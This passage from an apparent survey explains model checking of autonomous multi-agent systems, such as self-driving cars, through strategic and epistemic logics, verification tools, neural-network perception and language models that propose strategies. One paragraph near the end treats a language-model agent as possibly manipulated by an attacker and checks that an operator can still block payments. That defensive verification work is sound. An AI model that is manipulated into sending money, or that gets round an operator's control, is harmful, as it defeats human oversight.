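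The number of situations doesn't reliably predict how much computation a check needs, because a small set with no regular pattern can need a bigger diagram than a huge set with a simple pattern. *MCMAS-SLK* (2014) extends MCMAS to formulas that name strategies and assign them to agents, which can express properties such as that no agent would gain by changing only its own strategy. The size of the diagrams was the main obstacle to making this tool faster.

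Other tools cover different combinations of knowledge, memory and ability. MCK, by Gammie and van der Meyden, can evaluate K under perfect recall. STV searches for strategies under partial information, and two extensions are meant to keep its models manageable. *STV+Reductions* (2023) shrinks a model before checking it. With *STV+AGR* (2022), the engineer checks a system in parts, proving that one component works if the others meet certain assumptions and then proving that they do. *VITAMIN* (2024) is a modular framework that accepts several kinds of model, so users can add new logics without building a new tool.

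*ATL*AS* (Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli, 2025) presents a checker for ATL*, the larger logic in which one strategy can have several goals. In tests on artificial benchmarks and a cybersecurity scenario, it was faster than earlier tools. Checking finite runs took much less computation than checking infinite ones. A car's trips end, so an engineer may be able to check only finite runs.

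When a model is still too large, an engineer can merge situations. Lomuscio and Michaliszyn propose a logic for merged models in which a formula can be true, false or undefined. If she merges L and R in the crossing example, "there is a person ahead" is true, but "there is a person in the left lane" is undefined. A formula that is true or false in the merged model has the same value in the original. If the formula is undefined, she splits some of the merged situations and checks it again.

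The method takes polynomial time, but its operators are weaker. Strategies do not have to be uniform, so ⟨a⟩□φ means only that agent a *may* be able to keep φ true, and the car without brakes would pass. K φ counts as false only if φ is false. If φ is true but the agent doesn't know it, K φ is undefined, however finely the engineer splits the model. The method can therefore confirm that a car knows something, but not that it is unaware of something true. For example, it could not have shown that the underwater vehicle's mission controller knows that one of five faults has occurred but not which one.

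### A self-driving car in a car park

*Hybrid Verification Technique for Decision-Making of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Al-Nuaimi, Wibowo and colleagues, 2021) applied model checking to a small electric vehicle looking for a parking space. The vehicle normally drives at 5 mph. It slows to 2 mph when it detects something within 6 metres in front or 2 metres on any other side, and it stops when the distance falls to 3 metres in front or 1 metre elsewhere. A program with beliefs, rules and plans makes these decisions. The researchers used MCMAS to check the program's rules before the vehicle drove, and PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, while it was driving.

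They used MCMAS to check two properties. Rules are consistent if they can never make the same statement both true and false at the next step. For each statement B that the rules can change, the requirement is

⟨∅⟩□¬(⟨N⟩X B ∧ ⟨N⟩X ¬B),

which means that no reachable situation has one possible next step where B is true and another where B is false. A pair of rules that told the vehicle both to stop and not to stop for the same pedestrian would violate it. Rules are stable if the program always reaches a point where applying them again changes nothing, so that it finishes thinking and acts. The model had 1,052,670 reachable situations, and the check took 0.038 seconds.

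Neither consistency nor stability concerns what the vehicle knows or what any particular agent can do. The K in the paper's stability formula only marks whether a variable has a known value. A rule that made the vehicle speed up whenever it saw a pedestrian could be consistent and stable. The researchers used a separate worst-case calculation of distances to check that the rules prevent collisions.

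MCMAS could also have checked a knowledge requirement such as

□(normal speed → K(nobody within 6 metres in front)).

This check would be useful only if the model included runs in which the sensors miss someone. If the modeled vehicle always detected everyone present, the formula would follow from the speed rule, and the check would not test the sensors.

While the vehicle drives, its program builds small models of how nearby people and cars might move and updates them every 0.1 seconds. PRISM then calculates the highest probability that one of them comes within a metre of the vehicle if it keeps to its current plan. In one scenario, a pedestrian and another car were approaching:

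| Model | Situations | Time | Highest collision probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 1,238 | 0.036 s | 0.252 |
| Other car | 659 | 0.019 s | 0.003 |

The two calculations together took 0.055 seconds, fast enough for the vehicle to compare plans as it drives. A one-in-four risk is a good reason to choose another path, but the figure depends on the assumption that the pedestrian at first keeps to the same path with probability 0.6, changes path with probability 0.3 and stops with probability 0.1. Al-Nuaimi and colleagues acknowledge that such numbers may not match real behaviour. As a safeguard, the vehicle measures how fast people move and stops if someone approaches too quickly.

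Their study, which covers a car park at walking pace, shows that a model checker is fast enough to run in a car's control loop when the models are small. In *A Rational Agent Controlling an Autonomous Vehicle*, Fernandes, Custodio and colleagues (2017) had checked a vehicle program's choices against its beliefs in an even simpler world, a grid where the obstacles never move.

### Perception that a machine has learned

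Real cars recognise people with neural networks, which learn from examples and have no list of rules for a checker to read. An engineer can leave the network out of the model and include only its possible outputs, correct and incorrect. This keeps the model small, but the result of the check then depends on which errors she includes. If the model includes one run in which the network misses a person, the car cannot know that the road is empty, as with any sensor that can fail silently.

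The other option is to include the network itself. Many networks consist of units that add up weighted inputs and output the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Each unit follows one of two linear formulas, so a network of n units has at most 2ⁿ combinations of formulas. A solver can search these combinations for an input that produces a dangerous output, or prove that there is none. Akintunde, Lomuscio and colleagues developed methods of this kind for agents controlled by neural networks. The network must have finished learning, because a proof applies only to the weights it was made for.

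The engineer also has to assume how bright people can appear to the sensor, as a network with one unit shows. Suppose a sensor measures brightness x on a scale from 0 to 1, the unit outputs 2x − 1 if this is positive and 0 otherwise, and the car reports a person if the output is above 0.2. If people always have a brightness of at least 0.7, the output for them is at least 0.4 and the car never misses one, so when it reports nothing, it knows that nobody is there. But if someone in dark clothes can have a brightness of 0.55, the output is 0.1 and the car misses them.

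Stating the premise is harder than doing the calculation. The proof assumes that people have a brightness of at least 0.7, and for a real camera the corresponding premise would have to describe every image that can contain a person. Nobody can write such a description, which is why engineers use a learned network. They can describe some smaller sets of images, such as all those that differ only slightly from a given photograph, and prove that the network gives the same answer for every image in the set. These proofs are useful evidence, but an image of a person in an unfamiliar costume or posture may fall outside every such set.

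Kawamoto's statistical epistemic logic is closer to how engineers test networks. In its models of machine learning, each possible situation is a whole dataset instead of a single scene. Formulas can therefore express that a classifier is right in a certain proportion of cases, or that it stays accurate when the data change slightly. Such a result doesn't give the car knowledge about the person in front of it now. A network that misses one person in 10,000 can support a requirement about average belief, like those of Zamir and Moses, but not one that contains K.

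### Language models that propose strategies

Language models can help find strategies, which is the part of the work that takes the most computation. *A Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Strategy Synthesis for Strategic Logics* (Aruta, Malvone and colleagues, 2026) uses Qwen3-32B to suggest strategies and VITAMIN to check them. These are "natural" strategies, which are short ordered lists of rules such as "if the reading is 'nothing ahead', keep left; otherwise brake". A number k limits the total size of the rules' conditions. If k is fixed, the time for an exhaustive check grows only polynomially with the size of the system model, but the number of candidate strategies grows exponentially with k.

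The language model receives a description of the system, the goal and the limit k. If VITAMIN rejects its strategy, the model gets an explanation and can try again. On 1,411 test cases the system reached the right outcome 92% of the time. In 41 cases the language model proposed a strategy that didn't work, and in 72 it failed to find one although one might exist. The 92% leaves out another 51 cases in which a length limit cut off the model's answer. Counting these as failures lowers the figure to about 89%.

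An older tool, NatSTV, took about 0.8 seconds on a model with 6 situations and more than five minutes on one with 12, and it timed out at 14. The new system was slower on the smallest models, at about 70 seconds, but it handled 50 situations and a group of 11 agents in about 200 seconds. These models are still far smaller than the 10¹⁵ situations that tools can handle when they don't have to search for short strategies.

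VITAMIN checks each strategy the language model proposes, so the model's mistakes can't lead the system to accept a bad one. This makes the method suitable for proving that somebody *can* do something, for example that an operator can always stop a machine. It is much less suitable for proving that a system *cannot* cause harm, since the language model may fail to find a harmful strategy that exists. In such cases Aruta and colleagues also run an ordinary ATL check. If it shows that no strategy of any kind exists, then no short one exists either. Otherwise, only an exhaustive search can settle the question.

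The conditions in a natural strategy may mention any fact in the model, even one the agent cannot observe. At the crossing, VITAMIN could therefore certify "if the person is in the left lane, keep right; otherwise keep left" for a car whose sensor does not show which lane the person is in. To get a strategy the car can follow, an engineer has to restrict the conditions to facts the car can read from its sensors.

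An agent built on a language model is hard to check directly because its local state is the text it has received, including tool results, and there are far too many possible texts to list. An engineer can still check the system around it by letting the modelled agent take any permitted action at any time. She then checks a formula such as ⟨operator⟩□¬payment, which means that the operator can prevent a payment from ever going out. If the formula is true, it holds for any language model in that position, even one that an attacker has manipulated. The proof fails if the real agent has an action that the engineer left out, such as a second way to send money.

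### When the model or the formula is wrong

In 2015, Lomuscio and Michaliszyn criticised their own field because its results concerned models rather than the real machines people meet. Most tools at the time could check only a hand-written model, and those that checked program code directly had not worked well beyond small scenarios.

The best evidence that checking is useful comes from cases where a checker found a fault in a real program. In the satellite program of Dennis and colleagues, for example, a model checker found sequences of events that earlier tests had missed. Testers rarely try such sequences because each is unlikely and there are so many of them, but a model checker goes through them all. The underwater vehicle study is weaker evidence because the errors it exposed were in the researchers' own model, though it does show that checking can reveal mistakes in a model as well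 as in a design.

Even in the satellite example, where the program had few states and worked with simple statements, some of the checks were slow. Model checking suits faults in how a system handles combinations of rare events. It would not have suited the failure of Uber's software to recognise a woman with a bicycle, because the model would have had to describe what the sensors recorded and how the software classified it. Engineers get the most from a model checker if they keep the decision-making small and separate from perception, and test perception by other means.

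The formula can also misstate the property, in which case the checker's result doesn't show whether the property holds. In the car park study, for example, the vehicle and a pedestrian must stay at least a metre apart. To check this with PRISM, Al-Nuaimi and colleagues replaced the distance with separate comparisons of the x and y coordinates. In the formula they print, the two are too close if one x coordinate is greater than the other by at most 1, and the same is true of the y coordinates. If the two x coordinates are equal, neither is greater, so the formula is false. A pedestrian half a metre straight ahead of the vehicle therefore doesn't count as too close, and neither does one at exactly the same point. Replacing "greater than" with "greater than or equal to" corrects the mistake, which may not be in the code they ran.

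Researchers are now trying to have language models do this kind of translation. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026) is about turning ordinary sentences into formulas about strategies. This would help engineers who don't know the notation, but while VITAMIN can check whether a strategy achieves a goal, a program can't check whether a formula says what the engineer meant. "The car must always be able to avoid people" could become ⟨car⟩¬hit, K⟨car⟩¬hit or H ¬hit, and the sentence doesn't make clear which is right.

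Engineers can catch many of these errors by first trying a formula on a small model where they already know the right answer. On the crossing example, K⟨car⟩¬hit is true even when a car near the crossing cannot see anything in the fog. An engineer who expected the formula to rule this out will notice that she has written the wrong one. She can also add a fault to the model and check whether the formula becomes false. In the car park example, placing the pedestrian at the same point as the vehicle and checking whether PRISM reported a collision would have been enough.
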